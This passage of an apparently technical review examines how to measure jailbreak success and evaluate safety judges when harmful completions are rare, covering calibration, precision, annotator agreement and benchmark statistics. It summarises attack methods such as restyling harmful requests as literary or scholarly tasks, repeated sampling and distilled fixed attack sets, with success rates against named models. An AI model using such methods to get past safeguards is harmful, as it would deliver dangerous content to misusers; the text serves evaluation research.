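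Refusals would explain this. If Llama 2 refused most requests, a guard that seldom flags anything would usually be right and look well calibrated, while a guard that flags too much would look badly calibrated. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the 69 Llama 2 responses were harmful, so this explanation is a conjecture, but their F1 scores are compatible with it. All nine scores could arise if 6 of the 69 responses were harmful. For example, Llama-Guard could have caught two of the six with one false alarm, and the defensive Aegis-Guard five with 21 false alarms. Larger numbers of harmful responses would also fit the scores.

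Adjusting the guards' probabilities after training helped only a little. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant, which makes its confidence less extreme without changing its verdicts. It reduced average ECE on responses for eight of the nine guards, but never by more than 3.3 points. Batch calibration shifts the probabilities according to their average over a batch of unlabelled responses. On WildGuardMix it made seven of the nine guards worse, and MD-Judge's ECE rose from 7.7 to 22.9 per cent, although it fell slightly on each of the other three datasets. Liu and colleagues suspect label shift, meaning that the harmful rate changes but the kinds of harmful and harmless responses stay the same. Under certain assumptions, a team that knows the new harmful rate can correct for it directly.

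Jev has the same difficulty, even though it was trained specifically to give calibrated probabilities. Its ECE is only 0.047 when Guo and colleagues pool their benchmarks, but the median for a single benchmark is 0.168. Small samples explain part of the higher figure, since even a perfectly calibrated model would have a median of 0.074. Most of the rest arises because Jev's average probability on a benchmark is typically 12.5 percentage points above or below the actual failure rate. Pooling the benchmarks lets these errors cancel out.

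Guo and colleagues found that ten labelled examples were enough to choose a better threshold for flagging a response, which raised the median F1 from 0.71 to 0.79. This method is hard to apply to a closed model that refuses nearly everything, because at a 2 per cent harmful rate, ten responses picked at random would include no harmful completion about 82 per cent of the time.

### Precision from a balanced benchmark

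Gao tested four judges on the 596 responses in HarmBench's validation set. One was the HarmBench classifier built on Llama 2, and the other three were small open-weight chat models given a short instruction to decide whether the response complied with the harmful request. The classifier caught nearly all the harmful responses (recall 0.974), but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless (precision 0.835).

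From these two figures we can work out its false-positive rate. A recall of 0.974 means that the classifier caught 263 of the 270 harmful responses. For its precision to be 0.835, it must also have flagged about 52 of the 326 harmless ones, or 16 per cent. If $\pi$ is the harmful rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

At a harmful rate of 2 per cent, with $r$ and $f$ unchanged, this gives

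$$\frac{0.02\times0.974}{0.02\times0.974+0.98\times0.16}\approx0.11.$$

In the team's 1,000 responses, the classifier would flag 19 or 20 of the harmful completions and about 156 of the harmless responses, so eight out of nine flagged responses would be harmless. The team would record an attack success rate of about 17.6 per cent, when the true rate is 2 per cent.

Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision to remove the false positives. With his figure of 0.835, the team would reduce 17.6 per cent to 14.7, which is still about seven times too high. But he advises measuring precision on labelled responses from the same data, which would avoid the error. This also takes fairly little work, because precision concerns only the flagged responses and the team could read all 176.

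The figure of 11 per cent is calculated, not measured, and the real fall in precision may be smaller. Plain refusals are easier to recognise as harmless than many of the harmless responses in HarmBench's set. Mazeika and colleagues also used their classifier's verdicts to choose the responses, which probably brought in more false alarms than a random sample would have. If 900 of the team's 980 harmless responses were plain refusals that the classifier never flagged, and it flagged 16 per cent of the other 80, it would raise about 13 false alarms and its precision would be about 60 per cent. To match the original precision of 0.835, it would have to flag at most about 0.4 per cent of all harmless responses.

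Refusals may not be easy for every judge to classify, though. When Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a blank space, the three Llama-Guards gave an average probability of "safe" of about 62 per cent if the request was safe, but 16 to 29 per cent if it was unsafe. A blank response can't be harmful, so the guards' scores depended partly on the request. In attack-generated data every request is harmful, and a guard that scores this way might flag some refusals as harmful too.

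The three prompted judges made the opposite mistake from the classifier on Gao's test. They raised fewer false alarms but missed far more harm. In the table, the last three columns are calculated from his results:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% harmful | Accuracy at 2% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 90.1% | 16.0% | 11% | 84% |
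| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 77.2% | 12.6% | 10% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 62.1% | 0.9% | 28% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 57.1% | 0.6% | 16% | 98% |

At the lower harmful rate, accuracy ranks the judges in exactly the opposite order. Qwen2.5-3B, which found only 16 of the 270 harmful responses, comes first with 98 per cent, and the classifier that found 263 comes last. The precision estimates for the two Qwen models are rough because one model raised only three false alarms and the other only two. Gao did not tune the instructions, so better wording might improve recall, and he left larger closed models for later work. The poor recall is therefore weak evidence about prompted judges in general.

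### A dataset with a low harmful rate

Much of this arithmetic holds in real data with few harmful responses. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) sent about 6,000 requests to seven open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The requests came from AdvBench, two collections of prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions) and ordinary conversations in Chatbot Arena. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent. Dropping 56 unclear cases left 41,944 responses, of which 1,535 (3.66 per cent) were harmful.

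| Model | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.5% |

The average rate of unsafe responses was 5.55 per cent for the Gemma family, 2.35 per cent for Qwen and 2.13 per cent for Llama. The larger model was safer in the Llama and Qwen families, but the largest Gemma had the highest rate of any model. These figures are not success rates for attacks on well-aligned closed models. About half the requests were benign, which lowers the rates, and some of the "malicious" requests were injections with no harmful subject. Still, at least 93 per cent of the responses to requests labelled malicious were safe, so a request's label poorly predicts the label on its response.

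Mishra and colleagues then tested five classifiers on a held-out set of 6,998 responses, of which 3.56 per cent were harmful. WildGuard, as released, had a recall of 73.5 per cent and a precision of 50.1 per cent. Those figures give a false-positive rate of about 2.7 per cent, far below the HarmBench classifier's 16 per cent in Gao's test, yet about half of the responses WildGuard flagged were harmless. Llama Guard 3 did much worse, with a recall of 44.6 per cent and a precision of 17.4 per cent.

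Training on the corpus helped, although the shortage of harmful examples made this harder too. Ordinary training worked poorly, so Mishra and colleagues tried several remedies, such as repeating the harmful examples until they made up 20 per cent of the training data. The best result came from training Llama Guard 3 with extra weight on the harmful examples, which raised its recall to 87.6 per cent and its precision to 74.9 per cent. On a set as balanced as HarmBench's, the same error rates would give a precision above 98 per cent.

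They also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. A classifier that guesses at random scores about the same as the share of responses that are harmful, here 0.036, so the measure shows clearly whether a classifier can find rare cases. The trained Llama Guard 3 scored 0.885, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.84 to 0.93. Without the response, it scored 0.052, barely better than guessing. The other four trained classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.71, with overlapping intervals, so even about 250 harmful responses in the test set were too few to rank them.

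The 1,535 harmful responses were also concentrated on only 509 of the 6,000 requests, so an interval that treats the responses as independent will be too narrow. All seven models gave harmful responses to just 18 of the 509 requests (3.5 per cent), and exactly one model did so on 159. On another 43, all three Gemma models gave harmful responses and none of the others did. A team therefore can't assume that requests which produce harmful responses from one family of models will do so from another.

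### Agreement between annotators

Cohen's kappa compares $p_o$, the share of responses on which two annotators agree, with $p_e$, the share expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

When nearly all responses are harmless, two people who mark almost everything as harmless will agree most of the time by chance alone. Little agreement beyond chance is then possible, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply.

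Suppose two annotators each recognise 90 per cent of harmful responses, wrongly mark 2 per cent of harmless ones as harmful, and make their mistakes independently. When 45 per cent of responses are harmful, the annotators agree on 90 per cent of all responses and kappa is 0.79. When 2 per cent are harmful, they agree on 96 per cent, but kappa falls to 0.42. A reader who saw only the second kappa might conclude that the annotators were careless or the rules unclear.

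Two people labelled a sample of 1,050 responses from the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, 150 from each model. They agreed on 92.6 per cent, with a kappa of 0.66. One marked 161 responses as harmful (about 15 per cent) and the other 103 (about 10 per cent). The judge marked 163 of the sample as harmful, also about 15 per cent, but only 3.66 per cent of the whole corpus. That gap is too large for a random sample to produce by chance. Kappa might well have been lower in a sample with the corpus's harmful rate.

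Because the labels are so uneven, Mishra and colleagues also report a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50 per cent, which comes to 0.85. This version removes the penalty for a low harmful rate, but it can make the labels look more reliable than they are for harmful responses. We can work out from the published totals that both annotators marked 93 responses as harmful, the first alone marked another 68, and the second alone marked another 10. They therefore agreed on just 54 per cent of the 171 responses that at least one of them considered harmful. The overall agreement of 92.6 per cent comes mostly from the 879 responses that both considered harmless.

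For comparison, Guo and colleagues give a kappa of 0.74 for HarmBench's own annotators on that nearly balanced set. The two groups of annotators followed different rules and read responses from different models, so the difference in harmful rates is only one possible reason for the gap.

Labelling errors also do more damage when few completions are harmful. If an annotator wrongly labels 1 per cent of the team's 980 harmless responses as harmful, the dataset will contain about ten false examples of harm alongside the 20 real ones. A perfect judge would then appear to miss about a third of the harmful completions.

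### Response length and easy refusals

AUROC avoids some of these problems. It is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Changing the proportion of harmful responses does not by itself change AUROC, though any estimate based on 20 harmful completions is still noisy. AUROC does depend on how hard the harmless responses are to recognise.

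Guo and colleagues used response length as a simple baseline. On the three jailbreak benchmarks with enough examples of both classes, length alone reached a median AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.965 for Jev. Refusals tend to be short and harmful answers long, so length can nearly separate the two without any information about the words used. Guo and colleagues conclude that detecting refusals is partly a matter of measuring length.

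The opening of a response also reveals much about whether it is harmful. When Mishra and colleagues showed their trained classifiers only the first 30 per cent of each response, the area under the precision-recall curve was about 85 to 95 per cent of what it was with the whole text. For four of the five classifiers, most of the improvement over seeing the request alone came within the first tenth of the response. Early detection is useful for stopping a harmful answer, but these results also suggest that much of the task is noticing whether the model has begun to refuse.

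A high AUROC on such data can hide a complete failure on difficult cases. Suppose that 900 of the team's 980 harmless responses are short refusals, which a judge always scores below the harmful completions. The other 80 are safe completions, and the judge can't tell them from harmful completions at all. Its AUROC is

$$\frac{900\times1+80\times0.5}{980}\approx0.96.$$

If the team collected another 9,000 refusals, the figure would rise above 0.99, and the judge would still be guessing on every safe completion.

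## The case for keeping the attacks fixed

If a benchmark is meant to compare models, a shortage of harmful completions is no reason to change the attacks. Suppose a team attacked last year's version of a closed model and got 200 harmful completions from 1,000 attempts, then ran the same attacks on this year's version and got 20. The fall only counts as progress if the requests, attacks, number of attempts and judge all stayed the same. If the team had switched to a stronger attack and got 200 again, it could not have told whether the model had improved. On this view, the low harmful rate is the finding, and a team loses it by replacing its attacks whenever they stop working.

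Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) argue in *Jailbreak Distillation* against using attacks that adapt to each target. Such attacks give every model a different test, often with a different amount of computing, and small changes in the setup can shift the success rate considerably. One saved set of attacked requests gives every model the same test. It also takes less computing, because the compute-intensive search for working attacks happens only once.

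Even a result of zero carries information. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if none of 520 requests (the size of AdvBench) produces a harmful completion, the true rate is below 0.57 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. She also works out how far such a result should change someone's mind. If an unsafe model would give harmful completions at a rate $p_u$ and an acceptable one at a lower rate $p_s$, then $n$ harmless responses in a row multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by

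$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}.$$

With rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent and 520 requests, $\Lambda_0$ is about 0.07, so the odds shift towards the acceptable model by a factor of 14. With rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the factor is only 1.3. A fixed set of ordinary size can therefore give good evidence about fairly common failures but almost none about rare ones. The calculation treats the requests as independent and applies only to requests and attacks like those in the set.

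### Conditions for a valid comparison

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires that the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. To say what a rate estimates, a team has to specify what counts as success, the population of harmful requests, and the attacker's access and budget. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The second condition is measurement validity, which requires that each rate measure its quantity accurately.

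Published comparisons of attacks have failed in the same way. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method on a Llama 2 model and 0.31 for a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first method drew 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while the second drew one. If a single response has only a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is

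$$1-(1-0.01)^{392}\approx0.98.$$

Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks, with about 50 tries each, against a baseline that sent the plain request once. To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to one of the Llama 2 models 50 times each, and got at least one success on 83 per cent of them. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88 per cent on that model, and most of the others were below 60. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the apparent strength of those attacks may have come from the number of tries. Changing the number of tries therefore changes the test, even if the attack stays the same.

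Measurement validity is harder to secure, because the same judge can make different errors on different models. With harmful rate $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ as before, a team should expect to report a success rate of

$$\mathrm{E(ASR)}=\pi r+(1-\pi)f.$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50 per cent and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on each, but the reported rates are 46 and 60 per cent. These rates would result if the judge had a recall of 76 per cent and a false-positive rate of 16 per cent on one model, and 90 and 30 per cent on the other. Differences of this kind can reverse a ranking. In results from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, an attack's success rate was 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one judge, but 64 and 36 per cent with another.

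The problem grows as the harmful rate falls, since nearly everything then depends on $f$. Suppose a judge has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and a team runs the same 1,000 attacked requests on three generations of a model:

| Harmful completions | True success rate | Reported success rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 18.8% | 96% |
| 20 | 2% | 2.8% | 65% |
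| 2 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 15% |

The true rate falls by a factor of 100 and the reported rate by a factor of 16. By the third generation the team is mostly measuring its judge's false alarms, and a new style of refusal that confuses the judge would look like a loss of safety. For example, two judges often mistook the way Claude 2.1, a closed model, responded safely for harm, an error they rarely made on other models. People can catch such errors by reading the flagged responses, since there are only about 28 in the second generation and 12 in the third.

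Keeping the list of requests fixed also preserves its flaws. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests that Chu and colleagues had filed under political activities with OpenAI's usage policy. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, seven requests were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence of an unsafe model, even if researchers apply the list consistently.

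Chouldechova and colleagues therefore support only part of the case for fixed attacks. They require the measured quantities to be comparable, but they hold that repeating a procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. Running the same benchmark on two models may not give a valid comparison, because a developer may have trained the newer model on it. Different procedures can also measure the same thing. For example, a study of toxic language in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but different tests in English and French.

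### Fixed attacks and fixed responses

The argument so far concerns comparisons between models. To compare two judges, a team needs to give both the same labelled responses, but it doesn't need to rerun the attacks. Gao could test four judges on HarmBench's validation set without querying the models that produced the responses.

Rerunning fixed attacks on each new closed model produces a new set of responses every time. As more of those responses are refusals, precision, kappa and ECE all change, even if the judge has not. Fixed attacks still help explain why a judge raises more false alarms on one model than on its predecessor. Because the attacked requests are identical, the likely cause is a change in how the model answers.

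### Jailbreak Distillation

A fixed set can consist of recent, strong attacks. To build theirs, Zhang and colleagues took 200 requests from HarmBench and ran four recent published attack methods on four open-weight "development models" with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept the 500 attacked requests that succeeded on the most development models, and tested every other model on those 500. They assumed that an attacked request that works on several different models will also work on models it hasn't been tried on.

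A second selection rule goes through the 200 original requests and prefers candidates that succeed on development models where that request has not yet succeeded. This widens coverage but lowers the success rate somewhat. Zhang and colleagues compared the rules on ten models that were not used in the construction. They counted two models as separated when the 95 per cent intervals around their success rates did not overlap.

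| Set | Average success rate | Pairs of models separated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench requests | 18.4% | 75.6% |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% |
| Selected for coverage | 73.3% | 84.4% |
| Selected for success | 81.8% | 71.1% |

The most successful set of attacks separates the fewest pairs of models, fewer even than the plain requests, because most of its attacks work on most of the models. In Kaur's analysis, if an attack campaign has a 90 per cent chance of success against an unsafe model and 10 per cent against a safe one, a failed campaign shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. If the chance against the safe model is 85 per cent, the factor is only 1.5. A fixed set for comparing models should therefore succeed often on some and seldom on others.

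In a wider test on 13 held-out models, the set selected for success worked in more than 60 per cent of attempts against each model, including OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and o1. Against ten of the 13, its success rate was higher than its average against the development models. A fixed set can therefore work on models that its makers didn't use to develop it, and can produce many harmful completions from closed models of that period.

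The ten-model comparison included one model that was not among the 13, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and extra training to resist attacks. The attack set succeeded on only 7.0 per cent of attempts against it. A well-defended closed model may behave more like this one than like GPT-4o.

### Ageing and leakage

Any fixed set of attacks becomes a weaker test once developers know it, because they can train a model to refuse those particular attacks. Kaur distinguishes this from the broader ability to avoid harm however someone phrases the request. A model can learn the first without the second, since attacks can succeed again after rewording. When the success rate on a public set falls from 20 to 2 per cent, an outsider cannot tell how much of the fall comes from general robustness and how much from training on the test.

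Leakage is already common in other kinds of benchmark. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, examined 20 benchmarks and found that some public base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. Giving no credit for the leaked items cut some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. A list of harmful requests has no answer key, so a leak alone would not necessarily lower the attack success rate, but training a model to refuse the leaked requests would.

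Guard models may also have been trained on the tests. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave ten of them 1,445 requests, of which 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0 per cent of the public requests correctly but only 33.8 per cent of the new ones, while the accuracy of one of IBM's guards fell by just 6.5 points. Young suspects that the training data included public test data. The new requests also differed in kind from the public ones, with many disguised as business or research tasks, so part of the gap may come from difficulty. Young tested the guards on requests, not responses, so the result is only indirect evidence about judges. But a saved set of labelled responses carries a similar risk. If a judge's developer trained on HarmBench's validation set, the judge's calibration there is poor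 evidence of its calibration on new data.

Falling harmful rates also make models harder to compare on a fixed set of attacks. Kaur estimates that a test with HarmBench's 400 text requests would detect a fall in the harmful rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent only 18.7 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 3,700 requests per model. Even more are needed if the requests are written from shared templates. If they come in groups of ten and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 400 requests provide about as much information as 210 independent ones. An old set can still support the claim that a model's harmful rate on it is low, but two or three harmful completions are too few to rank the better models or the judges.

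### Renewing the set

Defenders of fixed sets reply that a set can stay fixed for a period and then be replaced for every model at once. Zhang and colleagues designed their method to allow this, since adding a new attack or development model mostly means running the same programs again. To test whether the results would hold, they built a second set that shared no attacked request with the original. The ten models ranked similarly on both sets, with four of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order. This gives a Kendall's tau of 0.822, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Removing both Llama models from the development group changed the attack success rate against the hardened Llama only from 7.0 to 5.6 per cent, and it remained the safest of the ten.

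Rankings were probably easier to reproduce in this group than they would be among the leading closed models, because attack success rates ranged from 7 per cent to above 97 per cent. Models that all refuse nearly everything have success rates much closer together.

Renewing the attacks also means new scores can't be compared with old ones unless someone runs the new set on the old models. This is easy with downloaded weights but impossible with retired closed models such as Claude 2.1.

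Keeping test sets secret has a similar limit. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold them under controlled access so that they don't leak. But to test a closed model, an evaluator must send every request to the developer's service. Unless the developer agrees not to keep the requests or train on them, the company with the most reason to use the test set can still do so.

A new set of attacks may still produce few harmful completions. Zhang and colleagues select attacks by their success on small open-weight models, and the closed models they tested date from 2024. If a current closed model resisted a new set as well as the hardened Llama did, 500 attacked requests would yield 35 harmful completions, too few for a precise estimate of a judge's recall.

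## The case for stronger attacks

A refusal shows that one attack failed, but the model might still give the same content to someone who tried harder. People who want harmful content can rephrase, retry and look up newer methods. On this view, the 980 harmless responses in the opening example may be due as much to the team's attacks as to the model. Evaluators call this under-elicitation, which means that a test fails to bring out all the harmful behaviour the model is capable of.

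The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires strong elicitation in model evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match the capabilities of potential misusers.

The argument also applies to judges, because a guard model in a real product has to recognise the responses that determined attackers obtain. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes judges as less reliable on responses to attacks and on responses from different models, and cites earlier findings that small changes in style can make judges miss many more harmful responses. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four safety judges, including HarmBench's Llama 2 classifier, on responses in different styles and on responses altered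 to mislead them. A benchmark made up of refusals and a few easy successes would not test a judge on such responses.

### The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark

Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (April 2026) reported in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* how much the harmful rate can depend on the form of a request. They took harmful requests from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and had a language model restyle them as literary or scholarly tasks with the same aim. The attacker needs no access to the target model's weights and sends each request once.

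Across 31 models, the original requests succeeded 3.84 per cent of the time and the restyled ones 55.75 per cent. (The paper also gives 55.14 per cent for the restyled requests, without explaining the difference.) The weakest of the five styles still succeeded 36.8 per cent of the time. The results for individual closed models vary widely. The last column below shows how many restyled requests a team would need to collect 270 harmful completions, the number in HarmBench's validation set, if the labels are right:

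| Model | Success rate on restyled requests | Requests needed for 270 harmful completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% | 2,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% | 1,700 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% | 890 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% | 370 |
| Grok 4.20 | 77.2% | 350 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 330 |

Gemini 3 Flash looked well defended in the tests by Hong and colleagues, where even the best attack succeeded on only 36 per cent of requests. Galisai and colleagues used different requests and judges, so the figures are not directly comparable, but someone who had seen only the earlier results would probably have expected far fewer harmful completions. Galisai and colleagues also did not tailor their requests to any model or retry them, as a real attacker could.

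The size of the gap depends on a judging method that nobody seems to have validated. Three open-weight models each labelled every response as safe or unsafe, with instructions to answer "unsafe" when uncertain, and the majority decided. People reviewed only responses that lacked a majority or were flagged as uncertain, and the paper reports no rate of agreement with human labels. All three judges were also among the 31 models tested, so each helped grade its own responses.

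The low rate on the original requests is weak evidence that the judges label restyled ones accurately, because the responses to the originals were probably mostly refusals, which are easy to label. A response to a restyled request is more likely to be a long analysis, which a judge biased towards "unsafe" may flag even if it contains nothing useful to a criminal. Judge error is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. If the true rate on restyled requests were also 3.84 per cent, the judges would have had to flag about 54 per cent of the harmless responses to produce a rate of 55.75 per cent. But for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a false-positive rate of 9.2 per cent could account for every apparent success. The evidence is therefore weakest for the models that refuse most, which cause the shortage of harmful completions.

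### Success and the number of attempts

An attacker can also simply try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64 per cent over 50 attempts and 87 per cent over 100. A model that looks safe when asked once may therefore offer little protection against someone willing to spend a few hours trying.

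*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of repeated sampling on a small Llama 2 model, using 50 AdvBench requests in their original wording and the software's default randomness setting. With one response per request, the prompted judge found no successes. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests, while one of the researchers, reading informally, put the share at about 42 per cent. If all 50 requests had been equally difficult, a success rate of 50 per cent after 100 attempts would imply about 0.7 per cent per attempt. At that rate, a single round of 50 requests would produce no harmful completion about 70 per cent of the time. Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm, and some of the responses were incoherent.

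The simple formula breaks down when requests differ in difficulty. In the table, the average success rate per attempt is always 2 per cent, but the requests share it out differently:

| Attempts per request | All requests at 2% | Requests spread evenly from 0 to 4% | One request in ten at 20%, the rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 57% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 76% | 10% |
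| 1,000 | 100% | 98% | 10% |

For a given average success rate, the formula gives the highest possible share of requests that succeed at least once. The actual share is lower whenever requests differ in difficulty, because extra attempts add little on easy requests and nothing on requests that never succeed.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this effect in data on repeated attacks with 159 HarmBench requests. The targets were Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models of about 2024 and a small Llama 3. For any one request, success rose with the number of attempts as the formula predicts. For the closed models, however, the average over requests, $\mathrm{ASR}_k$, rose much more slowly at high budgets and approximately followed a power law,

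$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}_k)\approx a\,k^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the attack. The cause is a group of requests with very low success rates, which go on failing long after the rest have succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that $b$ depends on how many requests lie close to zero. In the evenly spread column above, $b$ is 1, so at high budgets twice as many attempts leave half as many requests unbroken. If all requests were equally difficult, doubling the attempts would square that share, for example from 1 per cent to 0.01. The small Llama 3 did not follow a power law, because every request eventually succeeded within the budget and no group of very difficult ones remained.

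A success rate therefore means little unless the number of attempts is also given. On another small model, Nguyen and colleagues first gave one attack a single response per request and a second attack up to 25. The second had the higher success rate, 64 per cent to 32. When they allowed each attack at most five responses, the first had the higher rate, 66 per cent to 16. They had also reduced the number of separate searches that the second attack could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal. They recommend publishing a curve of success against budget instead of a single figure.

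The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, an older closed model, shows how easily readers can overlook the budget. It reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But as Kaur points out, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. The number of harmful responses could have been anywhere from 4 to 20 out of 1,640 (0.2 to 1.2 per cent), and the card doesn't give enough information to narrow this range.

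A stronger attack raises the harmful rate among responses, whereas repetition leaves it at 2 per cent and raises only the share of requests that succeed at least once. An attacker can ignore the low rate, but a team building a judge benchmark has to sort through the responses. Fifty attempts on each of 100 requests would give about 100 harmful completions and 4,900 harmless responses. In the last column of the table, all 100 harmful completions would come from ten requests, and many might be near copies of one another.

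### What a run of refusals can prove

Suppose that none of $n$ independent responses is harmful. At a true harmful rate of $p$, the probability of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

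$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if a model gives no harmful completions in n requests, the 95 per cent upper limit on its harmful rate is about 3/n. A thousand refusals in a row therefore give a limit of about 0.3 per cent. In the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 gave no harmful completions in the category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The percentages for other models imply that this category had about 45 restyled requests per model, so the limit for each Claude model is nearly 7 per cent.

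The same limit applies to a single request. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the standard estimate of the probability of success over several attempts is zero if no attempt has succeeded, even though the true probability may be higher. A request that has failed 100 times could still have a 3 per cent chance of success per attempt, and at that rate another 100 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

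No matter how many plain requests a model refuses, we can't put an upper limit on how often it will give harmful completions to restyled ones unless we have some reason to think the two behaviors are related.

Kaur also uses her odds calculation to find how many harmless responses a benchmark needs before it can certify a model as safe. If the acceptable harmful rate is half the unacceptable rate $p$, the number needed to shift the odds towards the acceptable rate by a factor $F$ is about

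$$n\approx\frac{2\ln F}{p}.$$

The exact numbers are:

| Unacceptable rate | Shift by a factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The appropriate factor depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would require a factor of 100. If the largest feasible benchmark is 100,000 independent requests, as Kaur assumes, no benchmark can provide a factor of 100 when the unacceptable rate is below about 0.009 per cent, or even a factor of 2 below about 0.0014 per cent. The largest of the eight test suites she examined has 2,100 items, which is enough for every column at an unacceptable rate of 1 per cent, but only for a factor of 2 at 0.1 per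 cent.

This gives supporters of stronger attacks a good statistical argument. If an attack raised the unacceptable rate from 0.01 to 1 per cent and the acceptable rate from 0.005 to 0.5 per cent, the number of harmless responses needed for a factor of 10 would fall from 46,049 to 458. Counting borderline responses as harmful can have a similar effect, though it changes what the benchmark measures.

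### One failure against a clean result

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful completion. The table shows how far each outcome shifts the odds for a benchmark of 520 requests. The figures come from her results, except for the row at 0.2 per cent, which follows from her formula:

| Unacceptable rate | No harmful completion | One harmful completion |
|---|---|---|
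| 1% | 14 towards safe | 6.8 towards safe |
| 0.5% | 3.7 towards safe | 1.8 towards safe |
| 0.2% | 1.7 towards safe | 1.2 towards unsafe |
| 0.1% | 1.3 towards safe | 1.5 towards unsafe |
| 0.01% | 1.03 towards safe | 1.9 towards unsafe |

When the unacceptable rate of harmful completions is above about 0.13 per cent, a clean result in 520 responses is more informative than a single harmful completion. At an unacceptable rate of 1 per cent, for example, an unsafe model should give about five harmful completions in 520 responses and an acceptable one between two and three, so a single harmful completion is itself evidence of safety. A clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the unacceptable rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent. Below that range, one failure is more informative than 520 refusals.

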